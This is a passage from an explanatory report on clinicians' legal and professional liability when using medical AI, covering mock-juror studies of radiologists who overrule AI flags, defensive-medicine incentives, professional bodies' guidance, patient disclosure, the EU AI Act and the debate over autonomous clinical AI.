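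Information about the device's errors made jurors more lenient. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2 Minute Medicine, 2025) reports that among participants who learned the false omission rate (the share of unflagged scans that do show the disease), 34.0% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 56.4% in the lung cancer case. This rate matters most when the device also missed the abnormality, because jurors then know that such misses happen. When the device raised a flag, jurors need to know how many of its flags are false. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that experts consider the error-rate finding significant because false positives are almost inevitable.

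### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026, Bernstein's team published a second experiment, in *Nature Health*, on whether the way a radiologist uses the device affects how jurors judge her. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a radiologist checks a head CT after a suspected stroke and misses a bleed that the device flags. The patient receives the clot-dissolving drug t-PA, which worsens the bleeding and causes permanent brain damage.

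Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 participants each read one of two versions of a case in which a radiologist found no bleed on a scan that the device flagged. In one version, she read the scan once, after the flag. In the other, she read it before seeing the device's output and again after the flag. Nearly 75% of participants said she had failed in her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. If the two groups were about the same size, the margin of error on this roughly 22-point difference is about 11 points either way.

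The experiment does not show why the radiologist fared better in the second version. She made an independent first reading, but she also read the scan twice instead of once, and jurors may have rewarded the extra effort. A third version, with two readings after the flag, would have separated these explanations. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That explanation fits poorly, because the radiologist who read the scan only once still overruled the AI.

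The 53% is close to the 56.3% from the version of the earlier experiment without a device, so a second reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing. But a second reading takes time, and Dr. Evans, who had 40 seconds per scan, could not have read every scan twice with any care.

### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

Earlier experiments concerned advice about treatment. In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues gave US adults a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. A device recommends either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as high, and the physician either follows the advice or gives the other dose. The patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher ratings meaning less risk of liability.

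Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with Americans, Germans and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide a case. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

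| Dose given | Device's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Usual | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Usual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the first two rows, the physician gives the same dose and causes the same harm, and only the device's advice differs. The Americans surveyed in 2020 rated her 1.22 points lower when the device had disagreed with her, and the difference was the same when she gave the high dose. In the 2023 American sample, the difference was 0.42 points for either dose. The German groups also rated her lower when the device disagreed, but some of those differences could be due to chance.

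These results, like Bernstein's, suggest that people judge the same conduct more harshly if a device advised against it. Tobia and colleagues did not test a version without a device, so they could not tell whether people judge a physician less harshly for agreeing with a device or more harshly for disagreeing with it. Bernstein's first experiment suggests that, at least for diagnosis, most of the effect comes from disagreement. Neither of his experiments included a clinician who followed a device's false flag, but the chemotherapy case did include a physician who followed bad advice, and people still rated her more favourably than one who rejected good advice.

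The findings fit less well with the view of Price and colleagues that usual care is a physician's safest course. When the device recommended the high dose, the Americans in 2020 rated giving it slightly more reasonable (5.09) than keeping to the usual dose (4.55). Tacconelli and colleagues call accepting and rejecting such advice statistically equivalent in all three groups, but they counted any difference smaller than half a standard deviation (about 0.8 points for the American sample) as equivalent. Their data therefore show that rejecting unusual advice gives little protection, though the risks of the two choices may still differ somewhat.

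### Judging a flag once the bleed is known

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was after learning that it happened. Lawsuits over rejected flags make this mistake easy. In 10,000 scans, the emergency physician disagrees with 945 of the head-CT device's flags, of which 855 are false. If she dismisses all 945, the patients with false flags have no missed bleed to sue over, so jurors see only cases from the other 90, in which the device was right. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that people are "vulnerable to believing that AI is more accurate than it really is". Jurors who hear about only one flag, which was correct, have little reason to doubt that belief.

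Some of the extra severity may be fair, though, because a flag is evidence that should make a clinician more careful. When the emergency physician's errors were independent of the device's, its flag justified a second scan, so if she dismissed it she made a worse decision than a colleague who had no device. But when she and the device tended to miss the same bleeds, a second scan was not quite worthwhile, and a jury that punished her for dismissing the flag would be judging her by the outcome.

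Researchers could separate hindsight from a fair reading of the evidence by asking some participants to judge the radiologist's decision before they learn whether there was a bleed. In all the experiments above, participants knew about the harm. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied a situation without harm. Participants imagined being patients while a technician performed an ultrasound scan, which always succeeded, though in some versions the technician made a mistake and then corrected it. The team pooled these results with those of an earlier study of academic advisers and found that mistakes lowered people's ratings of an expert even when AI helped to correct the mistakes. They measured trust rather than blame, but their results suggest that people hold mistakes against an expert even without a bad outcome.

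Telling jurors the error rate may not always help the physician. Her lawyer can say that nine in ten of the flags she disagrees with are false. The patient's lawyer can reply that one in ten such patients is bleeding, and that a second scan would have been easy to order.

### Why extra tests are safer for the clinician

Half the flags the head-CT device raises at the hospital are false, but the physician has a personal reason to act on all of them, because a needless scan is little trouble for her and losing a lawsuit could harm her a great deal. Suppose one in 20 patients whose bleeds she dismisses takes the case to a verdict, she loses 72.9% of these cases, and losing one is as bad for her as ordering 1,600 needless scans. The table compares her interests with her patients' over 10,000 scans, at the hospital and at the headache clinic, where only 2% of scans show a bleed. For patients,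 a missed bleed again counts as much as 20 needless scans.

| | Hospital | Headache clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed flags | 945 | 949 |
| Bleeds among them | 90 | 18 |
| Harm to patients if she dismisses every flag | 1,800 | 360 |
| Harm to patients if she follows up every flag | 855 | 931 |
| Cost to her if she dismisses every flag | about 5,250 | about 1,050 |
| Cost to her if she follows up every flag | 855 | 931 |

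Following up is better for the physician at both the hospital and the clinic, but it is better for patients only at the hospital. With these numbers, she protects herself by ordering a scan whenever the chance of a bleed is above about 1.7%, although a scan benefits patients only above 4.8%. Between those figures, she has a reason to order a scan that she judges clinically unnecessary. According to Bettelheim, Bernstein calls this "defensive medicine" and warns that it can increase costs and patients' anxiety.

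Jurors find against clinicians more often when they disagree with the device, and that is enough to create the problem at the clinic. If jurors found against her only 56.3% of the time, as they did when there was no device, dismissing the flags would cost her about 810, which is less than following them up would cost. Reading every scan both before and after seeing the device's output would have a similar effect, if the 53% from the *Nature Health* experiment applied to her.

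A physician can also avoid disagreement by accepting the device's recommendation. This is more dangerous when following the recommendation could cause serious harm, as stopping a blood thinner can. The chemotherapy experiments suggest that jurors would be fairly lenient towards a physician who followed bad advice, so she may be tempted to accept a recommendation she thinks is wrong. *Explainability matters* (2025) similarly describes following the machine as apparently the legally safer option in its analysis of liability rules.

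Some physicians already think about their liability when using AI. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried that colleagues would follow AI uncritically, which could itself be negligent. One said that keeping to institutional guidelines "protects you from liability", and another was unsure how recording whether she had accepted or rejected a recommendation would affect her liability. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), physicians wanted a drug-recommendation tool to show the contact details of someone who could check its output, so they could consult that person and document what they agreed. This self-protection can also help patients, because the person consulted may catch a mistake.

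A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked about AI-supported recommendations, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" A record of the device's output can make it harder to defend a clinician who rejected it. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep the device's findings permanently on the images, where a patient's lawyer could later find a flag that the radiologist dismissed.

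These interviews show what physicians fear, but not how often that fear leads them to order a test. A hospital could look for this effect by comparing how often its physicians follow up similar flags before and after their legal protection changes.

### What a real trial would add

Mock jurors read a short description and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear much more about the case and must reach a verdict together. Deliberation could correct a mistaken belief about AI, but it could also turn a modest difference in how individuals judge into a larger difference in verdicts. Suppose 12 jurors start with independent opinions and the initial majority always prevails. If each has a 56.3% chance of siding with the patient, as in the version without a device, a majority favors the patient about 56% of the time. If each has a 72.9% chance, that rises to about 92%. Real juries are not this simple,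 and many courts require unanimity or more than a bare majority.

Expert witnesses could matter even more. Tobia and colleagues note that a real jury would normally hear one expert who favoured taking the AI's advice and another who opposed it. An expert could also explain how often competent radiologists miss such a bleed, or why a flag on this kind of scan is often false. The German physicians in the later experiment give some idea of how experts might judge, but they came from four academic hospitals and may have had little experience of testifying.

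Jurors would also receive directions from a judge, which may change where they place the blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes an experiment in which 199 Americans divided fault among a victim, the user of an AI system, the organization that deployed it and the system itself. About a third gave the system some of the blame. When the researchers told them that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, that blame often moved to the user and the victim. The published summary does not describe the scenarios as medical, but a clinician would be in the user's position. If jurors in a malpractice case reacted the same way, correctly directing them that the device cannot be at fault could increase the share of blame they assign to the clinician.

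## Professional duties in using a device

The body that licenses a clinician can discipline her even if no patient was harmed, because professional duties concern how she works, whereas jurors judge her only after a patient has come to harm. Few disciplinary cases have involved AI so far. Patient Safety Learning reports that the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors in the UK, received eight complaints involving AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. Only two of the 2025 complaints led to an investigation. Because there are so few decisions, a clinician who wants to know her duties has to rely on what the professional bodies have written.

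### What four professional bodies require

These bodies differ in their power over doctors' licences. The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* explains how its general standards apply to AI, and a doctor who seriously breaches those standards can lose her licence. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license US doctors and advises them in *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The American Medical Association (AMA) is a membership organization and cannot take away a licence. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints the AMA delegates' policies on AI, which are separate from the AMA's Code of Medical Ethics. The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025), a federation of national associations, has no licensing power either.

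According to all four sources, physicians should be accountable for decisions they make with AI, but the sources differ on what physicians must know, what they must document and which skills they must keep practising.

| | Competence | Final judgment | Records | Maintaining skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMC | Work within the limits of her competence and keep up to date | She is responsible for the decisions she takes when using AI | Report incidents in which a device endangers a patient | Keep improving her performance; nothing specific on working without AI |
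| FSMB | Know about the tool's design, training data and outputs | Apply human judgment to every output | Document how she used the output, and her reasons if she departed from it | Maintain the skill that safe care requires; over-reliance can degrade it |
| AMA policy, in Tyroch | Be able to provide the same service without AI | With few exceptions, a physician can intervene or override | Note in the patient's record any AI use that directly affects care | No separate rule, but the competence standard implies one |
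| WMA | Know enough about AI to assess tools critically | Review every output before it shapes care | Hospitals track recommendations against final decisions | Keep core skills, with refresher training and plans for when the system fails |

Under the AMA's standard of competence, an emergency physician who cannot reliably read a head CT by herself would not qualify to oversee the head-CT device, so the hospital would need a radiologist on call. This protects patients where a radiologist is available, but it could rule out the device in a small hospital at night, where patients have the most to gain from it. The policy allows exceptions but doesn't list them.

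The WMA's rule on review is hard to apply literally, because software that moves a suspected stroke to the top of the reading queue affects care before any physician has looked at the scan. The WMA probably did not mean to ban such software, since it accepts elsewhere in the same statement that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks if humans remain accountable. But each hospital has to decide which tasks are defined well enough.

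The FSMB asks doctors to give reasons whether they follow an AI output or depart from it. A doctor who follows one should be ready to explain why, and doing so without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. If she departs from it, she should write down her reasons, which should generally be that the recommendation would not have met the standard of care. That requirement is too narrow for a case like Dr. Parker's, where both options were defensible and the patient's fear of bleeding could properly decide between them.

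The Federation of State Medical Boards would not ban devices that are too complex for anyone to understand. It expects a doctor to offer a "reasonable interpretation" of how such a device arrived at its output and to explain why following or ignoring the output was acceptable. She can often justify her decision without knowing how the device works, but asking her to explain how it reached its output encourages her to guess.

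Records of outputs and decisions could also show a clinician how often she errs, which she can seldom learn any other way. The WMA wants hospitals to keep such records but not to use them to penalize clinicians. Without that protection, a physician who expects to be penalized for disagreeing with the device has a reason to record that she agreed.

### Knowing the device

In a position paper for the American College of Physicians, Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues warn that relying on AI output without a basic understanding of the technology can have fatal consequences. The FSMB's version of the duty to understand AI tools, which covers design, training data and outputs, is reasonable for one device but unreasonable when a clinician uses many. Suppose a hospital has 200 clinicians and 30 devices, each device comes with new documents twice a year, and each set takes 20 minutes to read. Each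 clinician would spend 20 hours a year reading them, for a total of 4,000 hours across the staff. If one specialist read everything and wrote summaries that took two minutes to read, the total would fall to 420 hours, and the specialist would probably understand the documents better than the clinicians would.

A single clinician cannot detect some risks, however much she reads. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* describes a US rule under which physicians and hospitals must make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discrimination by algorithms. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but opposed the new liability for physicians. If the head-CT device missed 10% of bleeds in most patients but 20% in one ethnic group, a physician who sees ten bleeds a year in that group would expect two misses instead of one, which she could not distinguish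 from bad luck. A hospital network with 1,000 such bleeds would expect 200 misses instead of 100, a difference it could detect. What counts as a reasonable effort should therefore depend on how much data the physician or hospital has.

The professional bodies assign part of this work to others. The GMC recognizes that many doctors have no part in developing or buying the technology, and it expects those who do to remain responsible for that work. The FSMB wants whoever selects a tool to give physicians training and performance reports and to regularly review how well it works. Under the AMA policies that Tyroch reprints, developers should disclose which patients a tool is intended for, its known limitations, details of the training data and evidence from similar hospitals, and physicians should think carefully before using a tool if its developers don't disclose this.

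An individual clinician can find out which devices she is using, which patients they are meant for and which of their errors would do most harm, and she can read the warnings she receives. The hospital has to supply local error rates, training and someone to answer questions. The AMA now offers a course that uses simulated cases to let physicians practise skills such as deciding when to rely on a model that predicts a patient's risk of death. Such a course can teach good habits, but a physician cannot learn from it how her hospital's device performs on her own patients.

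### Refusing the device

The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* asks doctors to be satisfied that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. A doctor who isn't satisfied should not use it. That clearly covers a device its manufacturer has not validated for children, or one the hospital knows is failing. It is less clear what a doctor should do about a device that performs well on average but that nobody fully understands.

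Refusing such a device can cost patients more than using it. In the earlier comparison over 10,000 scans, a physician reading alone caused a total harm of 2,450, counted in needless follow-up scans. Following up whenever either she or the device found a bleed reduced this to 1,505 if their errors were independent, but raised it to 2,505 if they shared most of their misses. Suppose she doesn't know which is true and puts the chance of independent errors at p. The expected harm from using the device is:

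1,505p + 2,505(1 − p)

This is below 2,450 whenever p is above about 5.5%, so she should use the device unless she is almost certain that it shares most of her misses. Her ignorance of how it works doesn't change that. But the calculation depends on accuracy figures that hold for her patients, and she has none for a group on which nobody has tested the device.

A physician can also follow up a device's flags but take no reassurance from their absence. If she did this, the device could never lead her to miss a bleed she would otherwise have found. This would be difficult in practice, as shown by the mammography readers who overlooked cancers their device had not marked.

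AMA policy protects physicians from penalties for not using AI while standards are still changing, and it opposes making AI use a condition of a licence or payment. This protection is sensible when evidence is limited, but it becomes harder to justify as evidence accumulates, because patients then lose more when their doctor refuses to use AI. The FSMB already warns that doctors who underrate AI may not take full advantage of tools that improve outcomes, and Daneshvar and colleagues expect that medicine may one day require some of these tools.

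A doctor who decides that a device is dangerous also has to tell someone. The GMC directs doctors to its guidance on raising concerns, and they must report incidents in which a device puts a patient at risk or could have done so. A doctor who ignores the device without telling anyone protects her own patients but leaves her colleagues' patients at risk.

### When a signature counts as review

The FSMB regards failing to apply human judgment to an AI output as a violation of professional duty. A signature doesn't prove that anyone applied that judgment. The AMA cites ProPublica's reporting that the insurer Cigna used software to deny 300,000 claims in two months, with an average review time of 1.2 seconds per claim. Nobody can examine a claim that quickly, so a reviewer working at that pace can only have approved what the software had decided.

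Dr. Evans's case is less extreme because a radiologist can see some bleeds in the 40 seconds she has for each scan. The hospital could find out whether her review adds anything by slipping old scans into her ordinary work as well as her training. If she caught 30 of 50 bleeds that the device had missed, her review would be a useful check, but if she caught only three, it would add almost nothing, even if she had tried hard. Such tests would also reveal a loss of attention, which more time alone may not prevent. AHRQ notes that people tend to monitor a system less closely when it rarely makes errors, and that they scrutinize an output less if it confirms what they already suspect.

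Signing a report without reading the scan can itself cause harm. When the device raises no flag, the chance of a bleed is 1.2%. If a physician reads the scan independently and also sees nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If she signs without looking, it stays at 1.2%, but the doctor who takes over the patient sees a signed report and assumes that the lower figure applies. A hospital that cannot give its physicians time to review scans should record that only the device has read them, and should test the device as one that works without supervision.

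A physician in that position has a duty to object to the pace and not to sign for checks she has not made, though she may have little power to do more. Nazem (2026), in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, reports that doctors worry poorly implemented tools could add to their work and still leave them responsible for the tools' errors.

### Telling the patient

Professional bodies disagree about disclosure. The FSMB wants physicians to tell patients when and how they use AI in their care, and to obtain consent before using a tool. The AMA bases disclosure on risk and on how much the tool affects the decision. The WMA wants patients to be informed where possible and to be able to request a human-only assessment where feasible. Where patients cannot be expected to understand the technology, the WMA accepts "consent for governance", in which patients place justified trust in physicians, hospitals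 and regulators to protect them.

In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) argues that clinicians have no general moral obligation to tell patients they use machine learning, and he rejects four arguments for such an obligation. His claim covers only software that supports a clinician's decisions and does not continue learning after its release. He does not deny that telling patients may be wise or admirable.

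The argument from risk is that patients should be able to decide whether to accept the dangers of AI. Attackers could manipulate a device's input, its accuracy could fall at a new hospital, and it could be biased against some groups. Hatherley replies that such attacks are easy to detect and more likely to be used for insurance fraud than to injure patients. He argues that a device that performs badly or unfairly should be corrected or its role restricted, and that asking patients to accept its risks shifts responsibility away from the people who should have made it safe. He adds that nobody requires doctors to disclose their own unconscious biases.

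Dr. Cole's case supports Hatherley. Telling the child's parents that nobody had validated the device for children would not have made it acceptable to let the missing flag reassure her. But sound devices have risks too. Surgeons tell patients about the known complications of a well-performed operation, and nobody expects them to eliminate those complications first. Hatherley's reply shows that disclosure can't substitute for safety, but it doesn't show that the remaining risks are never serious enough to disclose.

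The argument from rights draws on the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who defend a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning that involves AI. Patients can't exercise that right if they don't know about the device. Ploug and Holm base it on a right to act on rational concerns about the future, such as a few companies coming to control diagnosis. Hatherley answers that this would let patients refuse almost anything in modern healthcare, since people also have rational concerns about how insurers manage care. And once scanners have machine learning built in, a hospital would need a second set of equipment for patients who refused it. This practical objection is strong against a right to demand an alternative, but weaker against a right to decline and go elsewhere. Letting patients go elsewhere places little burden on the hospital, though they would still need to know about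 the device.

Information is "material" if it is relevant enough to a patient's decision that consent without it is not properly informed. Jessica Findley and her co-authors argue that AI use is material because learning of it would probably lead many patients to decide differently. Hatherley gives four replies:

- Doctors draw on half-remembered lectures and on their last 30 patients without disclosing it, and the device plays a similar role.
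- Patients' preferences cannot settle what doctors owe them. In a homophobic society, many patients might change their minds on learning that their doctor was gay, and she would have no duty to tell them.
- People often distrust algorithms, but no study has shown that they distrust doctors who use them.
- Distrust of an algorithm that outperforms people is irrational, and the legal test asks what a reasonable patient would want to know.

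The last reply works only if the device performs better for this patient, which the clinician may not know. The comparison with half-remembered lectures also fails when a device contradicts her. Suppose she sees no bleed, the device flags one, and she is inclined to send the patient home. At this hospital, such a patient has about a 9.5% chance of a bleed. A reasonable patient would want to know that, though he might not care whether the warning came from software or a colleague. So a device's finding can be material even when the fact that a device was used is not.

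The argument from autonomy is that a device can bring someone else's values into a decision that belongs to the patient. Hatherley's examples include IBM's Watson for Oncology, which prioritised treatments likely to lengthen life over those likely to improve its quality. An opaque device may also leave a doctor unable to explain her diagnosis. Hatherley replies that textbooks contain values too, and that a doctor can still discuss every option with her patient as long as she knows which values the software favours. If she cannot explain her diagnosis, disclosing the device doesn't help, because she can add only that the diagnosis came from an AI.

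Clinicians who only partly understand a device often don't know which values its outputs reflect, so Hatherley's condition may not hold. Telling the patient that they used AI would not fix this. Clinicians protect the patient's autonomy by talking with him about which risks matter more to him, as Dr. Parker had a duty to do with her patient.

Hatherley fears that mandatory disclosure would let hospitals and developers avoid accountability by saying that the patient had agreed. That is a good reason to deny that disclosure excuses anyone, but it does not justify not telling patients that AI is being used. His four arguments also leave out one of the FSMB's grounds for consent, that a doctor may enter the patient's private information into the tool. A patient may be happy for software to read his scan but object to the developer keeping a copy.

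### What hospitals owe under the EU AI Act

Clinicians depend on their hospitals for much of what they need, and the EU's AI Act will make part of that a legal requirement. The Act generally treats medical software as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 14 requires the maker to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias and stop the system if necessary.

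Article 26 places duties on organizations that use such systems, including hospitals. A hospital must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system's operation, and if it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend use and inform the maker and the authorities. Dr. Evans's hospital has given her the authority to overrule the device, but a hospital that allows 40 seconds per scan would find it hard to argue that it also gives her the necessary support.

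Under the original Act, these duties were to apply from August 2026 for a list of uses that includes emergency patient triage, and from August 2027 for AI covered by existing product laws, such as those on medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, gave hospitals longer to prepare by moving these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). For the listed uses, Article 26 also requires the organization to tell people that the system helps to make decisions about them. A patient in a European emergency department may therefore have a legal right to this information, even though on Hatherley's view the doctor has no moral obligation to give it.

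Outside Europe, hospitals have more recommendations than rules. A resolution put to the AMA (2026) proposed regular physician-led meetings to review the outcome of every patient whose care involved an AI recommendation. A hospital where software processes every head CT would have too many cases to review. Staff would learn nearly as much from reviewing all the missed bleeds and a random sample of the other cases.

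### The case for removing the clinician's review

These duties all assume that a clinician's review makes care safer. In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla challenge this assumption. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some clinical work on its own by 2030 and think physicians who correct it will probably make its results worse.

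A 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, offers evidence on how human supervision affects AI's performance. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that adding AI improved people's performance where people did better than AI, but adding a person lowered AI's performance where AI did better. In a direct comparison, OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so 15.9% of the time on a subset of them.

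In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), Emanuel explained that as AI improves, a doctor who overrules it becomes more likely to introduce an error. Dr. Ames already introduced more errors than she corrected, discarding 14 of her device's right answers and correcting 12 of its errors.

The argument applies when a doctor replaces the AI's answer with her own. It doesn't apply when, for example, the rule is to follow up if either the physician or the head-CT device finds a bleed, because her finding then leads to another scan and doesn't cancel the device's finding. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Most authorized devices are in radiology, so the essay does not yet challenge the review of most of them.

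Two of the authors have a direct financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI-based primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. Sharma, in *Insights from Anjana Sharma, MD, MAS, on healthcare, AI, ethics, and thought*, asks whether this is not "the strongest possible conflict of interest". These interests are a good reason to check how the authors chose their evidence. They set aside an analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That may be fair, since models have improved quickly, but the models in their own evidence are also out of date. Doctors also have an interest in rules that keep them necessary,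 and neither side's interest shows that that side is wrong.

The AMA replied that physicians must remain in the loop. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want an emergency room to leave the treatment to a language model. Many people would not, but their reluctance doesn't show which care is better. He also said, correctly, that practicing medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test, but that doesn't settle whether a physician should review the test. Southwick reports that the AMA made a more specific case in a framework issued with the Digital Medicine Society the same week, which holds physicians responsible for balancing competing risks in light of each patient's circumstances and goals. That argument is strong for a choice like Dr. Parker's but weak for a question of fact,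 such as whether a scan shows a bleed.

The most serious objection is that almost all of the evidence comes from written cases and simulated patients. In one comparison, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The cardiologist Eric Topol called the claim that AI may outperform doctors "unproven" in real care. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* describes a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where AI support improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatments failed just as often. The trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it cannot show how AI would have done alone, but it does show that better scores on the steps of care may not make patients healthier.

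Emanuel accepts that real-world studies are scarce and says that the lack of regulatory, liability and payment rules holds them back. Prasad, a physician commenting on the dispute, finds the central claim entirely possible and is surprised that anyone disagrees. AI has also begun to do some clinical work unsupervised. Tyroch describes a pilot project in Utah in which the company Doctronic is allowed to use AI to renew prescriptions. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the AMA's delegates voted to seek laws requiring such tools to operate only at the direction of the treating physician.

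Prescription renewals would be a good test of the two positions. Researchers could randomly assign renewals to AI alone, to a physician alone or to AI with a physician's review, and count how many patients came to harm in each group. If clearly fewer patients came to harm with AI alone, a physician who followed the WMA's statement by reviewing every renewal would be putting her patients at greater risk of harm.
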